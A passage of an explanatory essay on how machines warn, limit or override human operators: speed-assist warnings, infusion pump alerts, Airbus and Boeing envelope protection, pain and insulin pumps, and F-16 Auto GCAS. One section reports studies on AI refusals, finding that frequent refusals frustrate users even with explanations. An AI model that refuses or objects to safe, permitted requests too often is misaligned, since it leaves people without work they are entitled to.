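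Drivers may therefore mind being held to the speed limit less than the warning noise, at least once they have tried both. They are less favourable when asked in advance. IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft from the American insurers' road-safety institute, cites research in which only about half of drivers would accept a system that actively slowed the car.

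Warnings can also be wrong. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, which assesses vehicles for insurers. The worst car showed the correct speed limit for 91.3% of the distance, just above the 90% that the European rule requires, but for only 74.3% of the places where the limit changed. The best car was correct for 98.4% of the distance but still wrong at about one change in ten. Some cars displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, including 5 mph and 100 mph.

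A long motorway with one speed limit can raise a car's score when accuracy is measured by distance, without testing the system much. Drivers are most likely to need the information when the limit changes, so they will judge the system mainly by how it handles changes, where it does worse. Counting errors at each change would be a better approval test. A simple fixed rule that discarded impossible limits would also remove the most obvious mistakes.

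### When confirmation becomes a habit

Hospitals have much larger records of people dismissing alerts. An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate, and many hospital pumps use fixed-rule software to compare the programmed dose with limits stored in a drug library. The operator is a nurse or other clinician, and the patient bears the risk, so studies of these pumps are useful for designing alerts but aren't evidence of how people respond to danger to themselves.

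*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps produced about one alert for every three infusions that used the drug library. Clinicians dismissed 96.4% of the 3.8 million alerts that they could dismiss. The dismissal rate was 92.9% for doses outside a soft limit and 97.8% for unusually large changes in the flow rate. Souza, Mourad and their colleagues all work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, although high dismissal rates are unlikely to make the product look good.

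*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in a newborn intensive care unit. Staff dismissed 79% of the alerts for doses above the soft maximum. Most of the alerts came from 17% of the infusions, so the nurses of a few patients repeatedly saw the same kind of message.

We don't know how many of these dismissals were appropriate, because Souza and colleagues had only totals, without the drugs, the patients or the clinicians' reasons. Many were probably right, since a nurse who deliberately raises a dose in large steps will trigger an alert each time. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews the same question for alerts that doctors see when prescribing. Those alerts often concern other problems, such as drug interactions, so the review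 can't establish how many pump alerts were dismissed appropriately.

A high dismissal rate also doesn't prove that the alerts were useless. Clinicians did not dismiss about 136,000 of them, or one in 28. But frequent alerts may make each one less effective, which the lane-change calculation ignored. After dismissing 27 harmless alerts in a row, a clinician will probably pay less attention to the twenty-eighth, even if that one matters.

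Operators are likely to confirm automatically when the same message appears often, the answer is nearly always yes, and one familiar button dismisses it. Designers can change all three conditions. A pump could ask for confirmation once for a planned series of increases, then again only if the nurse exceeds the plan. Hospitals can adjust soft limits that staff routinely exceed for good reasons. For the few orders that remain suspicious, the pump could ask the user to re-enter the total dose instead of pressing "yes", because typing the number requires some thought. Even this could become a habit if the pump required it every hour.

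For an insulin pump user at home, the number of alerts matters just as much. A user who has confirmed every large meal for a year will probably confirm an accidental second dose too. The pump should therefore reserve its most demanding confirmation for a dose that closely follows another, and accept doses for ordinary large meals without a prompt.

### Spoken reasons from language models

A machine with a language model can give its reason in a sentence and answer questions about it. Most research on how people react to such reasons concerns chatbots. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared five responses to a request: a bare refusal, an explained refusal, a change of subject, a vague partial answer and full compliance. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a review of earlier work, reports that people find brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than ones that inform or redirect them.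 This fits the advice to state a remedy, as in "I won't overtake now, but the road is clear after the bend," which tells the driver when overtaking may be possible.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an explanation helps when an AI refuses to answer. The 599 participants saw a series of 18 answers to factual questions, some correct and some false. Depending on the group, the AI never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. When it refused, it either gave no reason or said that it had found too little information or conflicting information.

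Explanations made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. People preferred a false answer to a refusal, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones. Refusing also didn't increase people's trust in the AI, because they rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused.

A car maker that trained its assistant on passengers' satisfaction ratings could therefore teach it to refuse too rarely. The frequency result suggests that a good explanation can't make up for objecting to too many safe orders, so designers should reduce false interventions first.

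These experiments measured opinions, and nobody's safety depended on the answers, so they don't show whether a driver who hears the reason for a refusal will give up a dangerous order. Briggs and Scheutz's protesting robot changed what people did, but it gave no safety reason. A direct test would put drivers in the same dangerous situation in a simulator, give each one a refusal alone, a refusal with a correct reason, or no refusal, and count how many insist on the order.

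A reason like "there is a van in the left lane" might work better than the chatbot's reasons, because the driver can look and check. But the reason can also be wrong, and Pathak and Krishna found that a model's stated confidence may not reveal the error. A language model should therefore not make up the reason for a warning after the fact. It is safer for the part of the system that detected the van to supply the reason, in fixed words if time is short, and for the language model to answer questions once the car is out of danger.

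## Limiting what the operator can command

Since operators can dismiss a warning, a designer may instead build a machine that carries out only the safe part of an order. A pilot who pulls back too hard then gets a steep climb instead of a stall, and a hospital patient who quickly presses a pain-relief button ten times gets one dose. The limits in airliners and drug pumps are mostly fixed rules.

### How an Airbus treats the pilot's input

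In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, and the computers move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers can therefore treat a movement of the stick as a request. Airbus has built envelope protection into its fly-by-wire airliners since the A320 entered service in 1988. When an A320 pilot pulls back on the sidestick, four things happen:

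1. The position of the stick requests a load factor, which is the lift from the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. Level flight is 1 g. At 2.5 g, the wings carry two and a half times the weight.
2. The computers compare the request with the load limit. If the pilot asks for more than 2.5 g with the flaps retracted, the aircraft pulls 2.5 g.
3. The computers also monitor the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Lift grows with this angle until the airflow breaks away and the wing stalls. Above a threshold short of the stall, the stick requests an angle of attack instead of a load. Pulling it fully back requests the largest angle the system permits, and releasing it returns the aircraft to the threshold.
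4. The computers signal hydraulic actuators to move the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose, only as far as the limits allow.

In its report on the A320 that ditched in the Hudson River, the NTSB, the American accident investigator, describes the third step. The table shows the main limits in "normal law", Airbus's name for the ordinary control mode. A pilot quotes the load and pitch figures for the A320 in a forum thread, *A320 Protections*. The bank figures are for the larger A380 and come from *Special Conditions* (2006), a set of requirements from the FAA, the American regulator.

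| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load | +2.5 g to −1 g with flaps retracted; +2 g to 0 g with flaps extended |
| Pitch | 30° nose up (25° with full flaps), less at low speed; 15° nose down |
| Bank | 67°; beyond 33°, the aircraft tends to roll back when the pilot releases the stick |
| Angle of attack | Depends on weight and flap setting; 17.5° for the aircraft in the Hudson accident |

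The bank limit allows roughly the steepest level turn that the load limit permits. In a level turn, the load factor is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, which gives 2.56 g at 67°.

The load limit matters only at higher speeds, because lift at a given angle of attack grows with the square of the speed. If an aircraft stalls at 130 knots in level flight, its wings cannot produce 2.5 g below 130 × √2.5, or about 206 knots. Below that speed, the wing reaches its maximum angle of attack before the aircraft reaches the load limit, so the load limit does not restrict the pilot.

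Normal law continues to work after any single failure. According to FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide from a flight-simulator project, certain double or triple failures put the aircraft into "alternate law" and others into "direct law". If the aircraft loses all electrical power, the pilot still has the rudder pedals and a wheel that adjusts the tail. Airbus acknowledges that some or all of the protections may be unavailable after multiple failures.

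Pulling the stick fully back produces the aircraft's best manoeuvre in normal law but can stall it in a lower one. Airbus (2023) tells crews to do this whenever they suddenly need that manoeuvre, for instance to avoid the ground. But if a stall warning sounds, they must immediately start a stall recovery, because the aircraft may have dropped into an unprotected law. A crew in that situation will also be dealing with several failures.

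### How Boeing lets the pilot insist

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, and its later 787 both use soft limits. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, calls soft limits "protection" and hard limits "limiting", but here "envelope protection" covers both. If a 777 pilot rolls past a set bank angle, a motor pushes back against the control wheel. The pilot feels that the aircraft is near the edge of its normal range, but can roll further by pushing harder than the motor.

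The 777 also has a guarded switch that gives the pilot direct control, according to an article in Aviation Today, which found no equivalent on Airbus aircraft. The 777's soft limits can also stop working, which Bartley says happens in "Secondary" mode, entered after enough failures. But 777 pilots have less reason to rely on these limits, because the control wheel never prevents a dangerous movement even when they are working.

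### China Airlines Flight 006

Supporters of soft limits often point to a recovery in an older aircraft without fly-by-wire controls. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP carrying 274 people was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), as the aircraft slowed, the autopilot held the altitude and turned the control wheel further and further left to keep the wings level, until the autopilot could turn the wheel no further. The aircraft began rolling right. After the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud.

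During the dive, the load reached 4.8 g and later 5.1 g. The forces tore large pieces off the tail, but the captain regained control at about 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco. Only two people had serious injuries. Airliners like this have a design limit of 2.5 g and a 50% safety margin, so the crew had exceeded even the 3.75 g that the structure should withstand. An Airbus would have limited the load to 2.5 g.

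In the Aviation Today article, Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who led the aircraft evaluation committee of the pilots' union ALPA, argues that pulling more than 3.8 g may damage an aircraft, but less than hitting the ground would. If a pilot sees a mountain ahead, it is better to bend a wing than to hit the mountain.

The accident report gives this argument less support than it seems to, because it establishes that the aircraft survived 5.1 g but not that it needed 5.1 g to recover. The captain did not know which way up the aircraft was while he was pulling back on the controls in cloud, and he stabilised it only after he came out at about 11,000 feet and saw the horizon. He also recalled the speed falling to between 80 and 100 knots during the descent, below the aircraft's stall speed of about 155 knots. A limit on the angle of attack would have helped him at that point.

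John Lauber of Airbus adds in Aviation Today that an A340 would never have entered the dive, because it would have stopped holding its altitude and descended to keep its speed. This is plausible, since the trouble began with an autopilot that held altitude while the speed fell, but the argument applies only to this case.

The 747SP was also light, weighing about 440,000 pounds compared with a maximum take-off weight of about 700,000. At 5.1 g its wings carried roughly 2.2 million pounds, less than the 2.6 million they would carry at 3.75 g with the aircraft fully loaded. The comparison is rough, because the fuel in the wings also affects how they bend, but it helps explain why the wings survived. A fixed limit of 2.5 g ignores weight, so it can forbid loads that the wings of a lightly loaded aircraft could easily carry.

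### What the extra load is worth

A simple calculation shows when a pilot would benefit from exceeding 2.5 g. Suppose an aircraft at 250 knots has to pull out of a descent. At constant speed it follows an arc with a radius of roughly V² / (g(n − 1)), where V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the load factor. The radius is about 1,120 metres at 2.5 g and 610 metres at 3.75 g. Ignoring the time the load takes to build up, the aircraft loses this much height before it levels off:

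| Descent angle | At 2.5 g | At 3.75 g | Height saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 17 m | 9 m | 8 m |
| 30° | 151 m | 82 m | 69 m |

The extra load saves little height in a shallow descent and much more in a steep dive. It also helps more when the ground is rising, because the aircraft starts to climb sooner. But crews who fly into the ground by mistake are often approaching an airport and flying too slowly for the wings to produce 2.5 g. The hard load limit is therefore the greatest disadvantage in fast, steep dives like the one over the Pacific, which the other Airbus limits are meant to prevent.

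As a compromise, Rogers proposed a button on the sidestick that would allow 3 g when pressed once and 3.5 g when pressed twice. Lauber objected that the extra half-g could turn the beginning of a stall into a full one, and that nobody had data for training pilots to use the button. The first objection is weak if the button relaxes only the load limit and leaves the angle-of-attack limit in place. The second is stronger, because few pilots experience anything close to 2.5 g in training, so most would first use the button in an emergency.

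The FAA's conditions for the A380 mention Airbus research on the same dispute. The research found that pilots rarely, if ever, use the spare capacity to avoid collisions, and that other features of the flight controls would have prevented most of the recorded upsets in which pilots exceeded the load limit. Airbus had an obvious interest in these findings, but the FAA accepted a load limit that the pilot cannot exceed.

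The union's formal position is more moderate than the remark about hitting the ground. In *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, Rogers (1999) accepts that pilots do not need the power to endanger the aircraft's structure. He wants them to be able to reach its real structural or aerodynamic limits in an emergency, so the dispute would cover only the range between 2.5 g and the aircraft's actual strength.

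His stronger argument is that designers cannot foresee every situation. In Warsaw in 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway and skimmed over the water. Its software required weight on both main wheels before it would allow reverse thrust, and for several seconds the wheels carried too little. The pilots could not override the software, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The rule sensibly prevented reverse thrust in the air, where it would be dangerous, but its designers had not anticipated a landing that put so little weight on the wheels.

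### What hard limits give the pilot

A hard limit can also let the operator do more. A pilot in an aircraft without one has a second or two to judge by feel how to pull hard enough to clear a hill without stalling. An Airbus pilot in normal law can pull the stick fully back at once, and the computers will keep the aircraft from stalling. Aviation Today reports that the aircraft then also retracts its speed brakes and applies take-off thrust, and that pilots who pull fully back lose less height than they would by controlling the aircraft manually. It adds that in most cases of flying into the ground, about 100 feet is the difference between survival and death.

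This benefit comes mainly from the angle-of-attack limit. Beyond the stall, pulling back further produces less lift, so a pilot almost never has a good reason to fly past that point. The load limit is harder to defend because wings can produce useful lift above 2.5 g.

A reader argued in a letter published by the economics blog Marginal Revolution that the differences between Airbus and Boeing are relatively minor, because in the vast majority of crashes the aircraft is flown into the ground under control and well within its limits. Limits play a larger role in more recent figures. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) finds that loss of control in flight caused the most fatal accidents between 2005 and 2025, followed by flight into terrain.

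### What the 89% figure compares

Airbus says that flight envelope protection has helped to reduce fatal loss-of-control accidents by 91%, and loss-of-control accidents that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond economic repair by 89%. Both figures compare what Airbus calls generation 4 jets, which have fly-by-wire controls and envelope protection, with generation 3 jets, which have electronic displays and flight management computers but no envelope protection.

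Generation 4 includes the Boeing 777 and 787, so the figure combines hard and soft limits and cannot show that hard limits are better. Airbus aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025 and therefore strongly affect the result, but comparing the manufacturers would require separate rates for each.

Much else changed between the generations. The 91% comes from comparing average rates over each generation's whole life. Generation 3 began flying in 1980, eight years before the A320, so generation 3's average includes more years when training was poorer and all flying was more dangerous. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture with part of the long decline in accidents. Generation 3 aircraft may also be older on average and fly for different airlines.

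Comparing the same years removes some of this difference. In the decade to 2025, generation 3 had about 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, and generation 4 had none. At generation 3's rate, the 21 million generation 4 flights in 2025 alone would have had about one such accident, so luck probably does not explain a decade without any.

Runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, give a rough idea of how much other improvements might explain. Limits on bank and angle of attack do little to prevent excursions, yet their fatal rate was still 60% lower in generation 4. If other improvements had also cut loss of control by 60%, its rate would have fallen from 100 to 40 without any protection. It fell to 9, so protection would account for a further drop of about 78%. This may understate the effect of protection, because Airbus attributes part of the reduction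 in runway excursions to better energy management on generation 4 aircraft.

The figures leave out some harm that limits might cause. Airbus does not count an accident as loss of control if a system failure was the main cause, so an accident in which a malfunctioning protection pushed an aircraft into the ground could be put in a different category. The data also exclude suicide. Envelope protection does little to prevent it, because a pilot can fly into a mountain without exceeding any limit on bank, pitch or load.

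Envelope protection has probably prevented many accidents, but these figures don't show whether hard or soft limits are better. SKYbrary's *SE040* (2022) describes a safety recommendation that manufacturers include protection against low speed and excessive bank in new designs, using either type of limit.

### The last 50 feet over the Hudson

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport. Both engines of the A320 lost nearly all their thrust, and the captain ditched in the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The accident is a good test of a hard limit because the captain was an alert expert who needed all the lift the aircraft could produce.

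Just before touchdown, a pilot normally raises the nose to slow the descent, which is called the flare. The captain gradually pulled the stick back below 100 feet and had it fully back in the last 50. The aircraft was already slow enough for the angle-of-attack protection to be active. According to the NTSB, the aircraft touched the water at an angle of attack between 13° and 14°, although the maximum for its weight and flap setting was 17.5°. The computers had reduced the effect of the captain's input and left about 3.5° unused.

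A forum post, *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, quotes the explanation. The software contained a term that damps slow up-and-down oscillations, which weakened the response to the stick. Damping makes sense at altitude, where an oscillation can continue for a minute, but it was less helpful two or three seconds before the aircraft hit the water.

The aircraft hit the water descending at 12.5 feet per second, but the certification analysis had assumed 3.5. The average pressure on the fuselage was about twice the assumed value, and the rear of the aircraft broke open. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* states that the protection "inhibited the flare".

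The NTSB is more favourable. It concludes that the aircraft provided the maximum performance for its weight and configuration at that time, and that the captain could pull fully back without risking a stall. The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with 3.5° of unused margin, unless "maximum performance" means the most the software would allow. The second matters because a stall at 50 feet could have dropped the aircraft into the river much harder.

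The unused margin was only part of the problem. For most of the descent, the aircraft flew at or slightly below the lowest speed that normally keeps it safely above the stall, which left little energy for the flare. An automatic low-speed warning might have alerted the captain, but ground-proximity alerts take priority over it and probably silenced it. The touchdown target was very difficult to meet in any case. In simulator tests, pilots who expected the engine failure met it in only one of twelve attempts.

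The NTSB recommended teaching pilots that the protection can weaken their inputs, which Airbus's training had not covered. Knowing this would help a pilot keep more speed for the flare. Engineers could also examine whether the damping needs to stay active so close to the surface, since training cannot restore the missing 3.5°.

### Limits on pain relief

Patient-controlled pain relief places hard limits on an operator who is ill, in pain and often drowsy from the drug. The patient presses a button, and a pump delivers a small dose of an opioid such as morphine into a vein. A single dose is rarely dangerous, but too many can stop the patient's breathing, so the pump limits the total dose over time.

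Suppose a clinician sets the dose at 1 milligram, the lockout interval at 6 minutes and the maximum at 8 milligrams in any 60 minutes. The lockout interval is the time after each dose during which the pump ignores the button. A patient in severe pain presses once a minute:

- The pump delivers the first dose at once and ignores the next five presses.
- It delivers another dose at 6 minutes, 12 minutes and so on. The eighth comes at 42 minutes.
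- It then refuses every press until 60 minutes have passed since the first dose.

In the first hour, the patient presses 60 times and receives 8 doses. The lockout alone would have allowed 10.

The lockout gives the patient some time to feel one dose before taking another. Ideally it would last until the drug reaches its full effect, but that can take 15 or 20 minutes for morphine, which is a long wait for someone in pain. With a 6-minute lockout, the patient can take three or four doses before the first has its full effect, so each dose has to be small. The hourly maximum limits the total if the patient keeps pressing the button.

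Neither limit guarantees safety, since 8 milligrams an hour may be too much for a frail patient. Before the drug becomes dangerous, the patient usually becomes too sleepy to press the button, which adds some protection. That protection is lost if a relative presses the button to keep a sleeping patient comfortable, even though the pump is working as designed. The limits also depend on correct settings. If someone loads a solution five times as strong as the one programmed, the pump can deliver up to 40 milligrams an hour.

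A key or code prevents the patient from changing any of these settings. This suits a hospital, where the drug can impair the patient's judgement and a nurse can come to assess the pain. Many pumps also record refused presses, which clinicians can learn from. Fifty-two in an hour, for example, may mean that the dose is too small. The limits restrict only how much of the drug the patient can take, and the patient can always refuse it by not pressing.

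### Limits on insulin

People who use insulin at home cannot have a nurse approve every mealtime dose, so most pumps limit the size of a single dose. The user can change this limit in the settings. It is often 10 units at first and can be raised to a built-in ceiling of 25 or 30.

If a user's largest normal dose is 12 units, a maximum of 15 would stop a dose of 20 entered by mistake for 2, while a maximum of 25 would let it through. The lower maximum would hardly inconvenience this user, but it would obstruct someone who regularly needs 18 units. No single maximum suits both a small child and a large adult with insulin resistance, so the user or clinician has to set it instead of the manufacturer.

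A maximum single dose doesn't protect a user who forgets having taken a lunchtime dose and takes it again, because each dose of 6 units is well below the 15-unit limit. The pump has to account for earlier insulin that is still active. If about 5 of the first 6 units remain, another 6 would bring the total to 11, and a limit of 10 active units would catch the mistake. But it would also catch a user who took insulin for a main course and then decided to have dessert, so a prompt to check is more suitable here than a refusal.

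Automatic suspension protects the user after the dose. A glucose sensor under the skin sends readings to the pump, which stops its background supply of insulin when glucose falls below a set level. Newer systems stop the supply earlier, when they predict low glucose within about half an hour. This helps most at night, when the user may sleep through an alarm.

Suspending the pump can only withhold insulin that it has not yet delivered. Suppose the pump supplies 1 unit of background insulin an hour and each unit lowers the user's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Suspending it for two hours withholds 2 units and avoids an eventual fall of 100 mg/dL. An accidental extra dose of 6 units would cause a fall of 300 mg/dL, so the user still has to eat sugar.

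Some systems restart the insulin supply after about two hours even if the glucose reading is still low, because a faulty sensor could otherwise leave the user without insulin all night. The user can usually restart it sooner. Very low glucose may have impaired their judgement, but a user who has just eaten may know that the reading will soon rise.

### Systems that patients build themselves

Some people with diabetes did not want to wait for manufacturers, so they wrote their own software to connect a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. One such system, OpenAPS, adjusts the background insulin every few minutes using published rules. Users can change nearly everything in it, but its designers included strict limits because the software acts while the user is asleep.

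The default setting in OpenAPS permits no extra insulin above the user's normal background supply, so the software can mainly reduce that supply until the user raises the setting. OpenAPS also caps the supply rate at the lowest of three numbers: the maximum set in the pump, three times the highest rate in the user's daily schedule, and four times the rate scheduled for that moment. If these are 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2 units an hour, the cap is 3.2. A mistake in one setting is less dangerous because the other two still apply.

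These limits restrict the software more than the person, who can still order a large dose by hand. AndroidAPS, a related system for phones, also limits the doses people order. It sets a maximum dose for each kind of user, such as 5 units for a young child and 17 for an adult, and users cannot raise it in the ordinary settings menu. New users must also complete a series of learning stages before the software adjusts their insulin fully automatically.

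Users can still change the ceiling, because the code is public and they build the app themselves. But they have to find the right line, edit it and rebuild the app. This effort guards against slips and impatience but offers little protection against deliberate self-harm, which calls for other measures.

### Where to put the limit and who sets it

Whether a limit is hard depends on who wants to exceed it and how quickly. The table compares the limits on this basis.

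| Limit | Who can exceed or change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Load limit on an Airbus | Nobody on board | A new software design |
| Bank limit on a 777 | The pilot | More force, at once |
| Hourly morphine maximum | A clinician | A key or code |
| Maximum insulin dose | The user, up to a built-in ceiling | The settings, before ordering the dose |
| AndroidAPS dose ceiling | The user | Editing the code and rebuilding the app |

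Changing a limit in advance is often better than overruling it in the moment. Someone who sets a maximum insulin dose while calm can consider what they normally need, and that maximum then protects them when they are tired or confused. But a pilot about to hit a hillside has no time to change a limit, so it must already allow whatever an emergency could require.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, requires the A350's load limiter to leave the aircraft enough capacity for certain manoeuvres. For example, the pilot must be able to reach 0 g readily from level flight, or at least change the flight path by 5° per second. The designer of any hard limit could similarly list the emergencies the operator might face and test whether the limit leaves enough range to handle each one.

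If exceeding the limit is sometimes useful but has drawbacks, a physical barrier may be enough. Rogers describes the MD-90 airliner, on which the pilot can push the throttles through a bar to get more than 30,000 pounds of thrust from engines that normally produce 25,000 or 28,000. The bar prevents accidental use, and the pilot can exceed the limit without the software having to verify the emergency.

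A hard limit is easiest to defend when exceeding it gives the operator nothing useful, as with an angle of attack beyond the stall. It is also defensible when someone competent can raise it in time, as a nurse can for a patient in pain. The Airbus load limit meets neither condition fully, so its defence depends on the evidence that pilots hardly ever need more than 2.5 g. Designers could check whether that remains true by recording every time a pilot reaches the limit and how the flight ends.

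## Taking control and giving it back

None of these limits would keep an aircraft from hitting the ground if its pilot passed out in a dive. In 2016 a student flying an F-16 fighter turned at more than 8 g, which drained the blood from the student's brain. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes an instructor in another jet repeatedly radioing "recover" as the student's aircraft fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. The aircraft then rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off, and the student survived.

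The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, had taken over. This fixed-rule software, in service on F-16s since 2014, controls the aircraft for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot.

### From prediction to recovery

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. Air Force Magazine explains what happens in flight:

1. GPS and inertial sensors locate the aircraft, and the software scans the map ahead for the highest points.
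2. The software continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment.
3. As this recovery path gets close to the terrain, arrow-shaped marks called chevrons converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds.
4. If the pilot does not act, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the software returns control to the pilot.

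The software checks the recovery path, not the current one, so a pilot can dive freely toward the ground while there is still room to pull out.

Most earlier systems triggered at a fixed height, which works badly for fighters. By the pull-out formula used earlier for airliners, an F-16 flying at 450 knots loses about 21 metres in a 5-g recovery from a 10° dive and 400 metres from a 45° dive. An alarm set at 400 metres would sound on many safe, shallow passes, while one set at 21 metres would sound too late in the steep dive. Auto GCAS therefore triggers based on the time left to recover. The F-22 has the same automatic recovery but kept a preset height as its trigger.

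To find out how late Auto GCAS could take over, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They also rated their anxiety, so that engineers could discard attempts where they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The pilots did not want to get within about 1.5 seconds of the last chance to recover. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call this interval the "nuisance budget", since a takeover within it will not seem premature to pilots. Auto GCAS acts when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain, which is too late for most pilots to react but early enough for a computer.

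The designers originally let the pilot override the recovery with any movement of the stick. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, as saying that a wrong input lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The software now ignores the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery, but the pilot can pull up harder. The first pilot it saved did so, reaching 7 g and recovering about 1,300 feet higher than the software would have alone.

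A pilot can still cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. The system lets the pilot assist the recovery but blocks the small, confused inputs that a disoriented pilot is likely to make. It doesn't protect a pilot who presses the switch because they are sure the aircraft is already upright.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

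Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. It must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand, or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. It must allow low flying, ground attack, air combat and close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The system's purpose comes last because a sudden 5-g climb can cause a collision with another aircraft in the formation, and faulty sensors could make the software pull the wrong way. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which explains an open-source version for civil aircraft, says that the system should do nothing if, for example, it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is.

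The second requirement comes from experience with warnings. The F-16 had already received six warning systems, but Air Force Research Laboratory programme manager Amy Burns told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) also puts preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

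A simple calculation supports that order. Suppose one system prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they bypass it for half of their flying, so it prevents only 49% overall. A second system acts later and prevents only 90%, but if pilots always leave it on, it prevents nearly twice as many crashes as the first. The argument is weaker if operators cannot bypass the system, although false interventions would still disrupt their work and could cause accidents.

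### Lives saved and pilots' trust

According to Shapiro, the developers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure by autumn 2010. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real ones, the true failure rate is probably below about one in 560. But the test pilots were alert and had planned the dives, so the tests are weak evidence of how often the software would miss an unexpected danger.

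The latest count of lives saved comes from NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a news report of 2 December on Israel's plan to install Auto GCAS. It cites the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division as saying that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped to develop the system. The counts also depend on judging that each pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easy for an unconscious student but less certain for a pilot who was already pulling up.

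FAA VAIL Project adds that F-16s have had no crashes of this kind since the Air Force installed the system. This can be true only of aircraft on which the system was installed and working. U.S. Air Force (2021) reports that an F-16 pilot became disoriented in bad weather in December 2020 and flew into the ground. The pilot had been troubleshooting a GPS fault shortly before. Auto GCAS needs the aircraft's position, so such a fault could keep it inactive when a disoriented pilot needs it.

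When Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, the main reason they gave for trusting Auto GCAS was that it avoided false alarms. They also liked the chevrons, which let them anticipate a takeover, and the recovery, which resembled what they would have done. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises a three-year study of operational F-16 pilots.

| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
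|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high | About 34% |

In the first year, some units flew with the system off. Pilots' opinion of it improved when they saw the cockpit video of the student's recovery. Fewer pilots took part in the study each year, so some of the increase in trust could be due to which pilots stayed. Still, pilots had good reason to trust the system more as they learned how it worked and experienced it themselves.

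High trust can be dangerous because pilots may start to rely on a system meant as a last resort. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly. A pilot who can see exactly how much room is left may fly closer to the ground, using up a margin the designers assumed would remain.

### A version for light aircraft

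Small civil aircraft also fly into the ground, but they cannot recover the way the fighter does. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, note that certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. A light aircraft may also lack the power to climb over a ridge. But it flies slowly enough to turn in a small space, so the software compares a straight climb with climbing turns to the left and right.

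Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested such a system in more than 60,000 simulated situations, and it prevented 98.5% of the collisions. They then replayed the recorded tracks of more than 8,000 real flights to see when it would have taken over. In over 30% of the flights, it would have activated unnecessarily at least once, mostly near airports. Some pilots were practising emergency landings, and others were touching down and taking off again without stopping.

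This version protects almost as well as the F-16's, but it is not ready when judged by the priorities set for the F-16. An aircraft has to approach the ground to land, so the software can't distinguish a landing from a crash by terrain and trajectory alone. It also needs runway locations, and even with those, a practice emergency landing in a field will look like an imminent crash.

### Emergency autoland

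Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot within seconds, which doesn't help passengers whose only pilot has collapsed. Garmin's Autoland, first certified in 2020, lands the aircraft instead. A passenger can start it with a guarded button, or it can start automatically. It selects an airport based on distance, weather, fuel, terrain and runway length. It controls the flight path, engine power, flaps, landing gear and brakes, and stops the engine after landing. It gives passengers updates and broadcasts messages to air traffic control throughout the flight. A pilot can cancel it at any time with the button that disconnects the autopilot.

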